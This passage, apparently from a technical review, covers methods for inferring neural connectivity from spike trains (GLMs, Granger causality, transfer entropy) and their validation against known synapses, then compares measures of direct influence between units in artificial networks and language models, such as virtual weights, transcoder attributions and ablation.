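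Couplings improved the model's predictions of a cell's spikes on single presentations of a stimulus by about 8%, measured in bits per spike. On nearly every trial, the coupled model predicted the spikes better than the cell's own average response did. Decoding the stimulus from the spikes with the coupled model also recovered 20% more information than with the uncoupled one. Couplings did not improve predictions of a cell's average response to a repeated stimulus, for which both models explained 80% to 95% of the variance in 26 of the 27 cells.

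Pillow and colleagues tested whether the improvement came from activity shared between cells or from a more flexible formula. They refitted the coupled model after replacing the spikes of each cell's neighbours with simulated responses to the same stimulus. This preserved the neighbours' relation to the stimulus but removed the noise correlations, and the improvement almost disappeared.

None of these tests can distinguish a synapse from a shared source of noise. Neighbouring cells of the same type had correlograms with sharp peaks at zero lag. Common input tends to produce such peaks, and fast couplings in both directions can imitate them. Pillow and colleagues compared the coupling filters only loosely to synapses or electrical contacts, called the fitted network functional connectivity, and warned that coupling "does not necessarily imply anatomical connections between cells". They named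 shared input noise as an alternative explanation, which later analysts took up. The recording was complete for parasol cells, but it did not include the cells deeper in the retina that provide their input.

### Granger causality and transfer entropy

Economists and information theorists had arrived at closely related methods. *Inferring neural information flow from spiking data* describes Granger causality, which the economist Clive Granger introduced in the 1960s. In this sense, series A causes series B if adding A's past improves a prediction of B's future that already uses the past of B and of any further series in the recording. The usual version predicts each series by linear regression, which suits continuous signals better than spikes.

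In *A Granger Causality Measure for Point Process Models*, Kim, Putrino and colleagues (2011) replaced the linear regression with a GLM. To test whether neuron A influences neuron B, they fit the model to B's spikes twice, once with every recorded neuron and again without A, re-estimating all the other terms. The test statistic is twice the difference in log-likelihood. If A has no influence, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each parameter removed.

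In the example above, testing for a link between A and B without C in the models gives a statistic of nearly 40, with two parameters removed. By chance it would exceed 14 only about once in a thousand tests, so the evidence for the false link would look overwhelming. With C in both models, the statistic would average only about 2, as expected by chance. Kim and colleagues simulated nine connected neurons for 100 seconds and recovered the wiring exactly, without adding links for indirect paths. Their test conditions were ideal, because they included every neuron and generated the spikes from the same kind of model they fitted.

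Some analyses described as Granger causality do not condition on other neurons. In *Maximum likelihood estimation of spatially dependent interactions in large populations*, the larger of the two models contains only the histories of the two neurons in the pair. That calculation would produce the false link if applied to A and B.

Transfer entropy measures the improvement in prediction as a reduction in uncertainty. Writing H for entropy, the uncertainty that remains about B's next value, the transfer entropy from A to B given C is

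T(A→B | C) = H(B now | past of B and C) − H(B now | past of A, B and C)

*Transfer Entropy as a Log-likelihood Ratio* (Barnett and Bossomaier, 2012) gives an example in which a binary series X copies the last value of another series Y with probability 0.4 and is otherwise set by a coin flip. Knowing Y's last value raises the chance of guessing X correctly from 50% to 70%, and the transfer entropy from Y to X is about 0.12 bits.

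*Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* (Barnett, 2009) proved the result in its title. Barnett and Bossomaier extended it to a broad class of models. They showed that, if the model is correct, the log-likelihood ratio per time step converges to the transfer entropy as the recording gets longer. For spike trains, *Transfer entropy in continuous time* (2016) reduces the calculation to a sum over the target's spikes. Each spike contributes the logarithm of the ratio between the firing rates predicted with and without knowledge of the source, and two fitted GLMs give these rates.

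Transfer entropy can be estimated without a model like the GLM, but this takes far more data. By Barnett and Bossomaier's formula, a model-free test that uses 10 milliseconds of history from two neurons, in 1-millisecond bins, has more than a million degrees of freedom. A GLM test that removes a coupling filter built from four basis functions has four degrees of freedom.

An improvement in prediction also differs from the strength of a connection. A neuron that rarely fires adds little to the prediction of its target, even if its synapse is strong. According to *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026), correlation between two processes lowers both measures. However, the test can succeed where the individual couplings are unreliable. In Chen and Yang's simulations of three neurons with strong, opposing excitation and inhibition, the GLM's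 couplings became inaccurate, but the measure of Kim and colleagues still performed well.

### The same formula as an artificial unit

Instead of a firing rate, a GLM can predict the probability that a neuron fires in a given bin. If u stands for the right-hand side of the GLM equation, the logistic version is

P(neuron i fires in bin t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

Truccolo and colleagues show that the exponential and logistic versions are equivalent when the bins are small. The exponential version sets the logarithm of the rate equal to u, while the logistic version sets the logarithm of the odds, P/(1 − P), equal to u. At a probability of 0.005, the odds are 0.005025, which is half a percent higher. The log-likelihood of the logistic version is also concave, even though its output is S-shaped, because it treats each bin as a yes-or-no event instead of a Poisson count.

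This is also the formula for an artificial unit with an S-shaped activation function. The unit described in the first section turned a sum of 0.87 into an activation of 0.70, and a logistic GLM with the same sum would give a neuron a 70% chance of firing. A coupling filter with a single lag is a single weight, and the order of the layers can replace the order in time. Fitting a GLM to one layer's activations, with the previous layer's activations as input, therefore seems a natural way to recover the weights between them.

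An artificial unit resembles a neuron in the GLM except in its output. The neuron fires at random with probability 0.70, whereas the unit usually outputs 0.70 itself. The likelihood and the chi-squared test depend on this randomness, as does the variation that let the fit separate A from C.

### When a coupling filter is a connection

A reliably non-zero coupling filter shows that one neuron's spikes help predict another's, given everything else in the model. It indicates a direct connection only if further conditions hold.

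- The model must include every source that influences both neurons, and every neuron on an indirect path between them that should not count as part of a direct connection. Zaytsev and colleagues note that the baseline can absorb some of the activity caused by unrecorded inputs. But the baseline is constant, so it cannot follow a shared input that rises and falls.

- Each neuron must vary in ways that the other inputs to the model do not fully determine. Random firing usually provides this variation in brains.

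- The model must have the right form, with the right curve and inputs that add up as it assumes. Pillow and colleagues tried several alternatives to the exponential. A rectified linear curve fitted much worse, while a flexible curve fitted slightly better and left the filters almost unchanged. Paninski proves that even the wrong curve can give a filter of the right shape, up to its overall size, if the inputs have a symmetrical distribution such as a Gaussian and the average input before a spike differs from the overall average. An experimenter can choose a stimulus with such a distribution, but spike trains consist of zeros and ones and do not have it.

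- No input may be close to a weighted sum of the others. Xin, Urban and colleagues (2026), in *A Population Coupling Model Identifies Reduced Propagation from V1*, call separate couplings redundant when neurons in a population fire alike, and propose modelling the population as a whole. Chen and Yang describe a related problem in networks where strong excitation and inhibition cancel, because many combinations of large opposing weights produce the same total input.

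- The bins must be short enough to separate a cause from its effect, unless the analyst knows the order from elsewhere, and the filters must be long enough to cover the delay.

- The connections must stay the same throughout the recording, or the model must allow for the change. Magrans de Abril and colleagues point out that synapses can strengthen or weaken over anything from tens of milliseconds to hours. A standard GLM fits one filter to the whole period, so a connection that was active for only part of it would appear as a weaker one that was active throughout.

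## How often these methods find real synapses

To find out how often a method is right, researchers need a network whose connections they already know. In a simulation they know the connections exactly, because the programmer sets them. In living tissue, the most direct way to identify connections is to put electrodes inside neurons and look for the small change in current or voltage that one neuron's spike causes in another. According to *Toward reliable machine learning models for neural circuit inference*, this is still feasible for only a small number of neurons, mostly in tissue kept in a dish. Tests in conditions closer to a living brain therefore involve fewer neurons and less certain knowledge of their connections.

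A method can miss real connections or report false ones. Recall is the share of real connections that it reports, and precision is the share of its reported connections that are real. Moving the threshold for reporting a connection usually raises one and lowers the other. The error rate over all pairs is less informative, because most pairs of neurons are unconnected. If 5% of pairs are connected, a method that reports no connections has an error rate of only 5%.

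### A thousand simulated neurons

The best result comes from Zaytsev and colleagues, who simulated a network of 1,000 neurons and misclassified only 0.73% of the million possible connections. Each possible connection existed with probability 0.2, giving about 160,000 excitatory and 40,000 inhibitory connections. The fit missed about 2,800 excitatory connections and falsely detected about 4,500, for a recall of 98% and a precision of 97%. It made no errors on the inhibitory connections, which were five times as strong.

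Conditions were close to ideal. The same kind of GLM generated and analysed the spikes, and the fit used the true transmission delay and the true decay time of a synapse's effect. All excitatory synapses had the same strength, as did all inhibitory ones. The recording covered every neuron for an hour, the neurons fired an average of 4.2 spikes per second, and the network received no outside input.

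Zaytsev and colleagues then relaxed some of these conditions. They generated the spikes with a more realistic neuron model, gave each neuron its own random outside input, and estimated the delay and decay time from the data. The error rate was 0.70%, so the mismatch between this neuron model and the fitted one did almost no harm. Next they let the strengths, delays and time constants vary by 20% to 40% around their averages, but the fit still assumed one delay and one decay time for the whole network. The error rate rose to 5.99%, and the fit found about 48,600 false excitatory connections alongside 150,700 real ones, a precision of 76%. A penalty on non-zero couplings raised the precision to 96% and cut the error rate to 3.64%, but recall fell from 94% to 82% because the penalty also removed weak real connections.

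The outside input was independent for each neuron, so even the hardest of these networks had no unrecorded source driving two neurons together.

### Three units in a crab

The stomatogastric ganglion is a small cluster of neurons that controls the muscles of a crab's stomach. Three of its units, called PD, LP and PY, repeatedly fire bursts in that order. Physiologists have worked out that five of the six possible directed connections between them exist, all inhibitory, and that the missing one runs from PY to PD.

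Gerhard, Kispersky and colleagues (2013), in *Successful Reconstruction of a Physiological Circuit with Known Connectivity*, fitted a GLM to recordings of 140 to 300 seconds from four animals. All six couplings were highly significant, including the one from PY to PD, which has no synapse behind it. Gerhard and colleagues therefore ranked the couplings by the area under each filter, and the coupling from PY to PD was the weakest in all four animals. A threshold just above it gives the correct wiring, but to place the threshold there they needed to know in advance roughly how many connections to expect.

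The rhythm also weakens the evidence from the four-out-of-four result. Three of the six couplings run against the firing order, and their receiving units were always silent at the lags the model covered. The best-fitting coupling is then minus infinity, as can happen in the short recordings described earlier, so Gerhard and colleagues had to impose a fixed limit. These three couplings would have come out as strongly inhibitory even if the synapses were weak. That left three candidates for the weakest coupling. All four animals share the same firing order, so any bias from the rhythm would probably recur in each.

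Ranking the same GLM's couplings by Granger causality, meaning by how much each one improved the likelihood, did not place the missing connection as the weakest in any of the four animals. A linear model of firing rates, with couplings ranked by area, placed it as the weakest in two. *Estimating Transfer Entropy in Continuous Time Between Neural Spike Trains* reports that a form of transfer entropy that needs no time bins recovered the correct dependencies in a simulated version of this circuit.

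Gerhard and colleagues also tested how drugs affect the couplings. Picrotoxin, which blocks inhibitory synapses in this circuit, weakened the five real couplings by an average of 85%. Caesium chloride blocks a current within each neuron and has no immediate effect on the synapses, but it made the couplings several times stronger, including each neuron's coupling to itself. A coupling filter therefore reflects how strongly a spike changes the target neuron's firing, which depends on both the synapse and the target's excitability.

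### Known inputs to a real cortical neuron

Volgushev, Ilin and Stevenson (2015), in *Identifying and Tracking Simulated Synaptic Inputs from Neuronal Firing*, replaced the inputs to a real neuron in a slice of rat visual cortex with a precomputed current, injected through an electrode inside the cell. The current was the sum of the inputs from 1,024 simulated neurons, half excitatory and half inhibitory, each firing about 5 times a second. The researchers therefore knew the timing and strength of every input, while the neuron itself turned the current into spikes.

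They then measured how much data a GLM needs before including a given input improves its prediction of the neuron's spikes. For an input of strength x, in multiples of the standard deviation σ of the injected current, and a neuron firing r times a second, the required time was roughly

T = c / (r · x²)

At 5 spikes per second, detecting an excitatory input of size xσ takes about 32/x² seconds. This is half a minute for an input of 1σ, about 8.5 minutes for one of 0.25σ, and about 24 minutes for an average input of 0.15σ. With some 15 minutes of data, Volgushev and colleagues could reliably detect only inputs above 0.25σ, which corresponds to a current of 18 to 27 picoamperes. Real excitatory inputs to such neurons average 15 to 25 picoamperes, so many ordinary synapses would go undetected in a recording of that length.

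The criterion is also lenient, because the model with the input only has to start predicting better than the model without it. Under the stricter test of Kobayashi and colleagues, detecting a typical cortical synapse required two hours of data at the same firing rates.

Because the simulated neurons fired independently of one another, the experiment measures how often a method misses real inputs, but not how often correlated neurons produce false ones. Independent firing also limited the benefit of conditioning on other inputs. Putting all 1,024 inputs into one model shortened the detection time by only about 6% compared with testing them one at a time, and that model pooled inputs that the researchers knew to be equally strong, which nobody could do with a real recording.

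### Bursting networks and a culture dish

Neurons grown in a dish tend to fire in bursts, with much of the network active at once. Donner, Bartram and colleagues (2024), in *Ensemble learning and ground-truth validation of synaptic connectivity inferred from spike trains*, compared six methods on such activity, first in simulation. Their simulated networks had 300 neurons, half of them inhibitory, with a connection probability of 0.05. Spikes recorded from a real culture provided part of the input, which made the simulated activity realistic.

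They scored each method by average precision. Each method ranks all pairs from most to least likely to be connected. Precision is the fraction of pairs above a threshold that are really connected, and the score averages it as the threshold moves down the list until every real connection is included. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one would score about 0.05 here.

In an hour of data with one burst every five seconds, transfer entropy scored 0.74. With one burst every second it scored 0.55, because it reported connections between many pairs that merely burst together. GLMCC, which fits a smooth background and a synaptic effect to each pair's correlogram, scored 0.76 and 0.79 in the same two conditions. It scored only 0.65 at an intermediate burst rate, so these results don't show that it is unaffected by bursting. Each burst rate was tested on only one simulated network, so some of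 these differences may come from the particular network.

The transfer entropy in this test compared two neurons at a time. Donner and colleagues also tested a GLM that conditions on the other recorded neurons, and its performance deteriorated strongly in the most bursty network too. They point out that every method worked from an incomplete sample of neurons, and a GLM can condition only on neurons that were recorded.

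They also trained a small artificial neural network on 25 other simulated networks to combine the outputs of all six methods. It outperformed each of the six, with an average precision of 0.88 at the intermediate burst rate.

For the test on living neurons, Donner and colleagues recorded cultures of rodent cortical neurons for about three hours. They then put an electrode inside each of three neurons, one at a time, to find out which of the other recorded neurons had synapses onto it. They identified 26 connections among 131 candidate pairs.

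| Method | Connections reported | Of these, real | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLMCC | 39 | 14 | 54% | 36% |
| Transfer entropy | 38 | 16 | 62% | 42% |
| Smoothed correlogram | 53 | 23 | 88% | 43% |
| Ensemble network | 26 | 17 | 65% | 65% |

GLMCC found 14 of the 26 real connections, a recall of 54%, but 25 of the 39 connections it reported were false, so its precision was 36%. Picking pairs at random would give a precision of 20%. The smoothed correlogram, which uses the hollow kernel described earlier, missed only three real connections but reported 30 false ones. The ensemble network, which Donner and colleagues did not retrain for the culture, missed nine real connections and reported nine false ones.

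GLMCC was the best of the six individual methods in simulation, but here the smoothed correlogram did better on both measures. These rankings are uncertain with so few connections. A recall of 14 out of 26 is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 70%.

The labels are also uncertain, because Donner and colleagues inferred them. They used the electrode to measure the currents flowing into the neuron, then regressed these on the spikes of the other recorded neurons. The currents are better evidence than the neuron's spikes, since an input can show up in the current whether or not the neuron fires. But an unrecorded neuron that fires together with a recorded one could still produce a false label. In simulations the labelling was accurate, though less so when neurons fired rarely or in a correlated way. Some of the "false" reports may therefore be real synapses that the regression missed.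 Stimulating the sending neurons one at a time, as Donner and colleagues recommend, would give more reliable labels.

Precision also depends on how common connections are. In the culture, a fifth of the candidate pairs were connected, and the smoothed correlogram wrongly reported connections in 30 of the 105 unconnected pairs (29%). If it made errors at the same rates in a network where 5% of pairs were connected, it would find 44 real connections and report 271 false ones among 1,000 pairs, a precision of 14%. The same calculation gives a precision of 29% for the ensemble network, so most of the connections reported by either method would be false.

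When the true connections are unknown, the choice of method strongly affects the result. Donner and colleagues applied all seven methods to six other cultures at the same significance level, and the share of pairs reported as connected ranged from 1% to 9%. For some measures of network structure, such as how often a neuron's partners are themselves connected, the methods differed more than the real networks differed from randomised ones. For rats, Kobayashi and colleagues could check only whether the types of connection that GLMCC inferred in the hippocampus matched other physiological evidence. This tests whether a connection is excitatory or inhibitory better than it tests whether the connection exists.

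### What conditioning gains in a synchronous network

Shorten, Priesemann and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence that conditioning helps, in *Inferring effective networks of spiking neurons*. They simulated 50 neurons, each with three excitatory and two inhibitory inputs from the others, so about 10% of the possible connections existed. Weakening inhibition relative to excitation made the neurons fire more synchronously.

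Their method builds a list of sources for each target neuron. At each step it adds the neuron with the largest transfer entropy to the target, given the sources already on the list, and stops when no remaining neuron adds significant information. Precision stayed above 0.9 at all three levels of synchrony, except where the method reported very few connections. With 3,000 spikes from the target (about ten minutes of recording at 5 Hz), precision and recall were both close to 1 in the least synchronous network. When the same estimator tested each pair on its own in the most synchronous network, it found about 60% of the real connections before false ones began to dominate.

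Synchrony also lowered the full method's recall, but only for inhibitory connections. When the whole network fires together, an inhibitory neuron and its target look positively correlated, as in the earlier three-unit example where a shared cause hid an inhibitory effect. The method can detect the inhibition only after identifying the target's excitatory inputs and conditioning on them, which takes more data.

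Shorten and colleagues ran two other methods on the same spikes. CoNNECT, which uses neural networks trained in advance, had a precision mostly between 0.1 and 0.2, little better than the 0.1 expected from guessing. A GLM also had much lower precision than their own method, and in the most synchronous network it reported almost half of all possible connections. Even if it had found every real connection, its precision there would have been little more than 0.2.

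This GLM conditioned on the other neurons, and the data covered the whole network, so missing neurons cannot explain the failure, but the model's settings might. Shorten and colleagues used bins of 20 milliseconds, far wider than a synaptic delay, though they had used the true wiring to choose the settings that worked best on these networks. Bins of 40 milliseconds lowered the precision further. An experimenter who does not know the wiring could not tune the model this way and might do worse.

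Chen and Yang's comparison also depends on how the GLM was set up. They tested their flux-counting method against a GLM, linear Granger causality and a version of Granger causality for spikes, using three simulated neurons. They scored each method by the cosine of the angle between the inferred and true weights, which is 1 if every weight has the right sign and relative size. With weak connections, flux counting, the GLM and the spike-based measure performed comparably in some conditions, while linear Granger causality did poorly. Under strong coupling, the GLM became less accurate once a connection's strength was comparable to the gap between a neuron's resting voltage and its threshold, while flux counting and the spike-based measure stayed above or near 0.85.

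Chen and Yang attribute the drop to the cancellation of excitation and inhibition described earlier. But their spike-based Granger measure also came from a GLM, since it summed the coefficients of a logistic regression on past spikes. The model they labelled "GLM" used the other neurons' voltages as inputs instead of their spikes, and it had no penalty on large weights, whereas the spike-based model had a small one. Either difference could explain the gap, so the result is weak evidence against GLMs in general.

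Flux counting is hard to apply to larger networks because it requires observing the network in every possible firing pattern, and the number of patterns doubles with each added neuron. For a simulated network of 100 neurons, Chen and Yang therefore analysed the neurons two at a time and three at a time. Where the two analyses agreed on a connection's sign, they were right for 91% of inhibitory connections but only 36% of excitatory ones. Chen and Yang attribute the difference to the method's bias towards negative couplings. Calling every connection inhibitory would score 100% on inhibitory connections and 0% on excitatory ones, so the 91% alone is weak evidence that the method can identify inhibitory connections.

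### Recording time, firing rate and inhibition

In all of these studies that varied recording length, longer recordings helped to find real connections. Zaytsev and colleagues found that the noise in their estimated weights shrank roughly with the square root of the recording time, as the relative noise in a correlogram does. When Donner and colleagues shortened their recordings from 60 minutes to 10, every method they tested became less accurate. GLMCC lost the most accuracy, and the ensemble network remained more accurate than the others.

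Higher firing rates have much the same effect as longer recordings, because both supply more spikes. In experiments by Volgushev and colleagues, an excitatory input of 1σ took 111 seconds to detect when the neuron fired once a second and 18 seconds when it fired ten times a second. An inferred map therefore underrepresents quiet neurons, whatever their actual connections.

More data does not remove false connections that have a systematic cause. In the crab recordings, 15 seconds were enough to make all six couplings highly significant, and a longer recording would only have made the false one more significant. Synchrony is the main source of such errors in these tests. It worsened the results of methods that compare two neurons at a time and of the GLMs in both Donner et al. and Shorten et al. The conditioned transfer entropy kept its precision, but it was tested in a network where every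 neuron was available for conditioning.

Inhibitory connections are usually harder to find than excitatory ones of the same strength. In the experiments with injected current, they needed about 32% more data. In simulations by Donner and colleagues, GLMCC was less reliable for inhibitory connections, and most methods improved when 80% of the neurons were made excitatory. The difficulty varies with the network and the method. Zaytsev and colleagues had no trouble finding inhibitory synapses that were five times as strong as the excitatory ones. The GLM of Shorten and colleagues had better recall for inhibitory connections than for excitatory ones, while their transfer entropy method showed the opposite pattern on the same spikes.

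## What counts as a direct dependency between artificial units

For neurons, a direct dependency meant a synapse, and the hard part was finding which pairs had one. In an artificial network, anyone with a copy of the model can look up every weight. But the weight is only one of several quantities that could count as the direct influence of one unit on another, and these can differ even in sign.

### Five measurements on three neurons

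Most language models are transformers, whose layers communicate through a running sum called the residual stream. Every layer adds its output to the sum, and every later layer reads from it. Suppose that the stream consists of just two numbers, both zero at the start, and that neurons A, M and B sit in successive layers. Each reads the stream through its input weights and adds to it through its output weights:

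| Neuron | Input weights | Bias | Output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | not needed here | not needed here | (2, 1) |
| M | (1, 0) | −1 | (0, −2) |
| B | (1, 1) | 1 | not needed here |

M and B are ReLU neurons, so each outputs zero when its sum is negative. On one input, A has an activation of 1 and adds (2, 1) to the stream. M computes 2 − 1 = 1 and adds (0, −2), which leaves (2, −1). B then computes 2 − 1 + 1 = 2.

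If A and B were in adjacent layers of an ordinary network, a single stored weight would connect them, and that weight would be the direct influence of A on B, as Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) of the AI company Anthropic put it in *Circuit Tracing*. Here the model stores no such number. Its counterpart is the product of A's output weights and B's input weights, 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, which researchers call a virtual weight. The same calculation gives 2 from A to M and −2 from M to B, so the network reduces to

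M = ReLU(2A − 1)

B = ReLU(3A − 2M + 1)

The derivative measures how fast B changes when A changes slightly. If M stays fixed, the derivative is 3, the same as the virtual weight. If M changes with A, it is 3 − 2 × 2 = −1, so raising A from 1 to 1.1 lowers B from 2 to 1.9. Unlike the weight, the derivative depends on the input. When A is 0.2, M outputs 0 and both derivatives are 3. When other units push B's sum well below zero, both derivatives are 0.

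Ablation removes A altogether, here by setting it to zero. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines the total effect as the change this causes when everything downstream is free to respond. The direct effect is the change when all the other units are reset to the values they had before the ablation. Removing A also reduces M to 0, so B falls from 2 to 1, a total effect of −1. If M is kept at 1, B's sum is −1 and its output is 0, a direct effect of −2.

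| Measure of A's influence on B | Value when A = 1 |
|---|---|
| Virtual weight | 3 |
| Derivative, M fixed | 3 |
| Derivative, M free | −1 |
| Change when A is removed, M fixed (direct effect) | −2 |
| Change when A is removed, M free (total effect) | −1 |

A small increase in A lowers B, and so does removing A. Both results are right, because B rises with A until A reaches 0.5 and then falls. Removing A has a direct effect of −2 on B's output, instead of −3, only because the output cannot go below zero. Removing A changes B's sum before the ReLU by −3 directly and by +2 through M, and these add up exactly to the total effect of −1. Ameisen and colleagues measure influence on this sum for that reason.

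As with the chain in the first section, a regression that includes M estimates the derivative with M held fixed, averaged over the recorded inputs. A regression that omits M estimates the derivative with M free to vary, provided nothing else drives both A and B.

### A large weight that does nothing

Suppose that A fires only in French text and B only in computer code. Whenever A has an activation of 1, other units bring B's sum to −8. The virtual weight of 3 raises the sum to −5, so B stays at zero. In code, B fires but A is already zero. Removing A therefore never changes B on real text, despite the weight of 3. The derivative can mislead here too. In code it is 3, because raising A would raise B, but A is always zero there.

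Such weights are common in language models because of superposition, in which a model represents more features than its residual stream has dimensions. Three features represented in a plane, for example, cannot all be at right angles to one another. If they are evenly spaced, they are 120 degrees apart, so a unit that reads along one feature's direction also picks up −0.5 times the value of each of the others, even if the features are unrelated. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) shows that superposition forces spurious weights between features, and that these can overlap in size with real weights, so ignoring small weights does not reliably separate the two.

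Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found a large weight with little effect in a one-layer transformer. Of all the direct virtual weights from the token "IN" to the model's next-token predictions, the largest raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The weight shifts the predictions slightly, always in the wrong direction, but its effect is about a thousand times smaller than those of the most effective weights from the same token. In a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, many virtual weights connect features that were never active together across millions of tokens.

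Turner and colleagues rewrote the 2.9 million parameters of their small model as about 331 million virtual weights and removed them in order of effect, weakest first. Removing 70% raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only about 0.01, compared with a loss of about 3.3 at the end of training. Removing the same number in order of size, smallest first, raised the loss far more. Size can still be a useful guide. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were the ones that helped the model predict Chinese characters.

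### Features without weights

Some units in the last example are not neurons. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features that are easier to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to express a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The original model has no weights between these features. If a layer of neurons lies between two features, the influence of one on the other varies with the input. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) notes that describing such interactions in general takes a lot of computation over a large dataset.

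A transcoder avoids this by learning to imitate a whole layer of neurons. It reads what the layer reads and predicts what the layer outputs, using features that have fixed input and output weights. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, write the contribution of feature s to a later feature t as

activation of s × (output weights of s · input weights of t)

Only the activation varies with the input. The product in brackets is a virtual weight, like the 3 between A and B, but it belongs to the transcoder, not the model under study.

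Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature can write to every later layer as well as its own. When they replaced the neurons of an 18-layer model with the features of their largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on about half of the test prompts. To study a single prompt, they added a correction that makes the outputs match exactly, but they warn that the original model may still have reached its output by different steps.

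Whether a dependency counts as direct can depend on the transcoder. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version collapsed them all into first-layer features. On one capital-city prompt, the average path from input to output was 3.7 steps with separate transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it may hide steps in the model's computation. In the longer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features repeatedly reinforced each other, which the cross-layer graph could not show.

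Other choices of unit are possible. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) suggests that some transcoder features may be groups of neurons that fire together. Merging each group into one node would make the graphs more compact. Goodfire, an interpretability company, works on methods that split up a model's parameters instead of its activations.

In the three-neuron network, leaving M out of the set likewise changes the derivative from 3 to −1. Both numbers are correct, so a claim that A excites B directly makes sense only if it specifies the other units in the set.

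### Weights combined with co-activation

For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues draw an edge between two active features, with a strength equal to the first feature's activation times its weight to the second. This weight covers paths through the residual stream and attention heads, while a path through a third feature counts as indirect. They keep the attention patterns fixed at their values on that prompt, so the edges leave out any influence that one feature has by changing where the model attends, which can be the most important step. For example, when "Aunt" appears again after "Aunt Sally", their graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but does not explain why the model attended to it.

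A map that holds for all prompts needs a way to discount weights like the one from French to code. Ameisen and colleagues multiply the virtual weight Vᵢⱼ from feature i to feature j by a measure of how active i is when j is active. With angle brackets for an average over many tokens, their two versions are

expected residual attribution = Vᵢⱼ · ⟨aᵢ when aⱼ > 0, otherwise 0⟩

target-weighted version = Vᵢⱼ · ⟨aᵢ · aⱼ⟩ / ⟨aⱼ⟩

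where aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations. The second version gives more weight to tokens on which j is strongly active, because weak activations are harder to interpret. If two features are never active together, both versions are zero.

The correction can also promote a weak connection. If Q has a virtual weight of only 0.1 to B but an activation of 2 whenever B is active, its target-weighted score is 0.2. That puts Q above the French neuron A, whose weight is 30 times as large but whose score is 0. Ameisen and colleagues found many extremely small weights with strong scores. A common input to Q and B would raise the score, because the co-activation factor is functional connectivity without any conditioning. Multiplying by the weight prevents false links only when the weight is exactly zero, which is rare in a crowded residual stream. The score also changes with the text used to compute it, an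 objection that Golimblevskaia and colleagues raise.

Inhibition causes a different error. Suppose that A has a weight of −3 to B, and that A is active, with an activation of 1, only on tokens where B's sum would otherwise be 2. A then keeps B silent on those tokens, so the two are never active together and both scores are zero, even though removing A would make B fire at 2. Co-activation is therefore zero both when a connection is never used and when it inhibits its target completely.

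Despite these problems, interventions give the approach some support. Ameisen and colleagues measured each feature's influence on another in the single-prompt graphs, summed over all paths, and compared it with the change in the second feature when they ablated the first in the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers after the ablation but much worse many layers later. Turner and colleagues found that the two co-activation scores rank weights similarly to their own measure of a weight's effect on the output.

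### Why use activations alone

Both of these methods multiply weights by activations, so leaving out the weights seems to discard half of the evidence. One reason to leave them out is that they may be secret, though a company that withholds its weights usually withholds the activations too. This reason would apply if a developer gave an outside auditor recordings of a model's activations but not the model itself.

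A stronger reason to infer dependencies from activations is that some units, such as sparse autoencoder features on either side of a layer of neurons, have no weights between them. Training a transcoder would supply weights, but it would take considerable compute, and the weights would describe an approximation of the model. Regression on recorded feature activations could estimate the dependencies without a transcoder, although the estimates would still depend on the chosen features.

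Olah and colleagues define a spurious weight by what happens to the model's loss when they remove it, and note that testing every weight this way is impractical in a large model. Ten million features have a hundred trillion ordered pairs. Activation statistics can narrow these down to a shortlist for ablation, though this saves less computation when the units are larger. Li and colleagues needed about 15 minutes on one processor to map 1,024 attention heads from weights and correlations together, but ablating 1,024 heads one at a time is also feasible.

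A weight describes how one unit could affect another, while activations show what units do when the model processes real text. But a unit's activity doesn't establish that the model uses it. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* found, in toy examples and artificial networks, that a unit's recorded activity may be a poor indicator of its contribution to the result, because later units transform that activity.

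### Interventions can mislead too

Ablation can mislead as a final test of a map inferred from recordings, because the effect of cutting a connection can depend on what else is removed with it. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, tested ablation exhaustively on a network of 19 neurons that played the arcade game Space Invaders. The intact network scored 337 on average, against 148 for random play. The most damaging single cut was to the connection from one output neuron to itself, yet removing that neuron together with all 11 of its connections, including the one to itself, did no harm.

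The neuron stood for "no action". One of the network's inputs excited it, and the loop inhibited it. When the loop was removed, the input drove the neuron so strongly that the player froze. Cutting the input's connection to the neuron as well restored the score. Cutting only that connection changed little, because the loop was already suppressing the neuron. Removing one connection at a time would therefore have missed this strong connection.

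Fakhar and Hilgetag got a more coherent ranking by removing many combinations of elements and averaging each element's contribution over them (its Shapley value). By this measure, the "no action" neuron was the most important in the network, and the connection from its input was harmful on average. Their ranking does not show which neurons directly influence which others, because they measured effects on the game score.

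In language models, the main difficulty is that later layers appear to compensate for an ablation. When McGrath and colleagues removed an attention layer from a 7-billion-parameter model, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, and layers that had been suppressing the answer did so less. In the middle of the network, these changes offset about 70% of the ablation's direct effect, so the total effect was less than a third of the direct effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that a few neurons often accounted for most of a layer's compensation, while many others changed slightly in ways that cancelled out.

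Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the network is not reacting to damage. In the three-neuron example, M opposes A's effect on B in the intact network. Removing A also removes that opposition, so B falls by 1 instead of 2 without M taking on a new role.

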